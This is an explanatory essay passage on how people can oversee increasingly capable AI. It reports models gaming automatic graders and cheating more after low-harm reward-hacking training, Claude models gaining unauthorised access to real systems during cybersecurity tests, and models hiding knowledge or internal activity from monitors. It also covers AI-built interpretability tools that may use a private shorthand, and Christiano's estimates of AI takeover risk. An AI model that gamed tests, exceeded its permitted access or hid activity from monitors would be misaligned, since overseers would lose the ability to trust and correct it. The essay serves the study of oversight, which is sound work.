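Christiano also worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, so models learn to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the automatic tests 40 per cent of the time, and a cheat passes 90 per cent. If the grader can't tell them apart, training will reward a cheating attempt more than twice as often as an honest one.

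What a model learns this way can carry over to more serious tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

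Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related fault in models without such training. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, partly because a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blamed its own security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

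Retraining can also hide a fault without removing it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, so a model could fail an exam on hacking and still contain the answers. Training a model to pass a monitor's checks on its internal activity might similarly teach it to hide certain activity from the monitor, and the overseer would then lose a useful source of evidence.

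### What still depends on the overseer

Each power includes some work that an overseer can do however wide the expertise gap, and some that requires understanding.

| Power | Does not require the AI's level of skill | Requires more understanding as the AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Counting planted cheats, or answers that change with an irrelevant detail | Recognising unplanned faults, and writing tests the AI will not recognise |
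| Comparing copies | Finding that two copies behave differently | Judging which copy is right |
| Choosing the training | Retraining the AI and measuring whether its score changes | Knowing which behaviour deserves a reward |
| Examining internal activity | Measuring how well a description reconstructs the activity | Judging whether the description is true |

An overseer can therefore detect favouritism more easily than error. To catch the medical AI that treated florists differently, the overseer only had to know that a patient's job should not affect the decision. Finding out whether either group received the right advice would require medical knowledge or results from real patients.

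### Tools built by AI

An overseer who lacks the necessary understanding can ask another AI for help, but then has to decide whether to trust that AI. Anthropic's method for translating a model's activity into descriptions relies on copies of that same model. A description scores well if one copy can reconstruct the activity from it, even if it doesn't mean what a human reader would take it to mean. Similarly, two people who describe paintings over the phone for each other to reproduce might develop a private shorthand, which an eavesdropper could misunderstand even if every reproduction was perfect.

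Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Several approaches together might do better. If three approaches each had an independent 40 per cent chance of working, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one would work. But they could all fail for the same reason, such as the AI recognising every test.

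In lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026, *Driverless*), Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Christiano put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These estimates are one person's judgement, but Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

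He mainly hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while rapidly improving one another. People would then have to judge a safety method they could not have devised. They could try it on smaller models and count how often those models cheated, but a more capable model might recognise the same tests.
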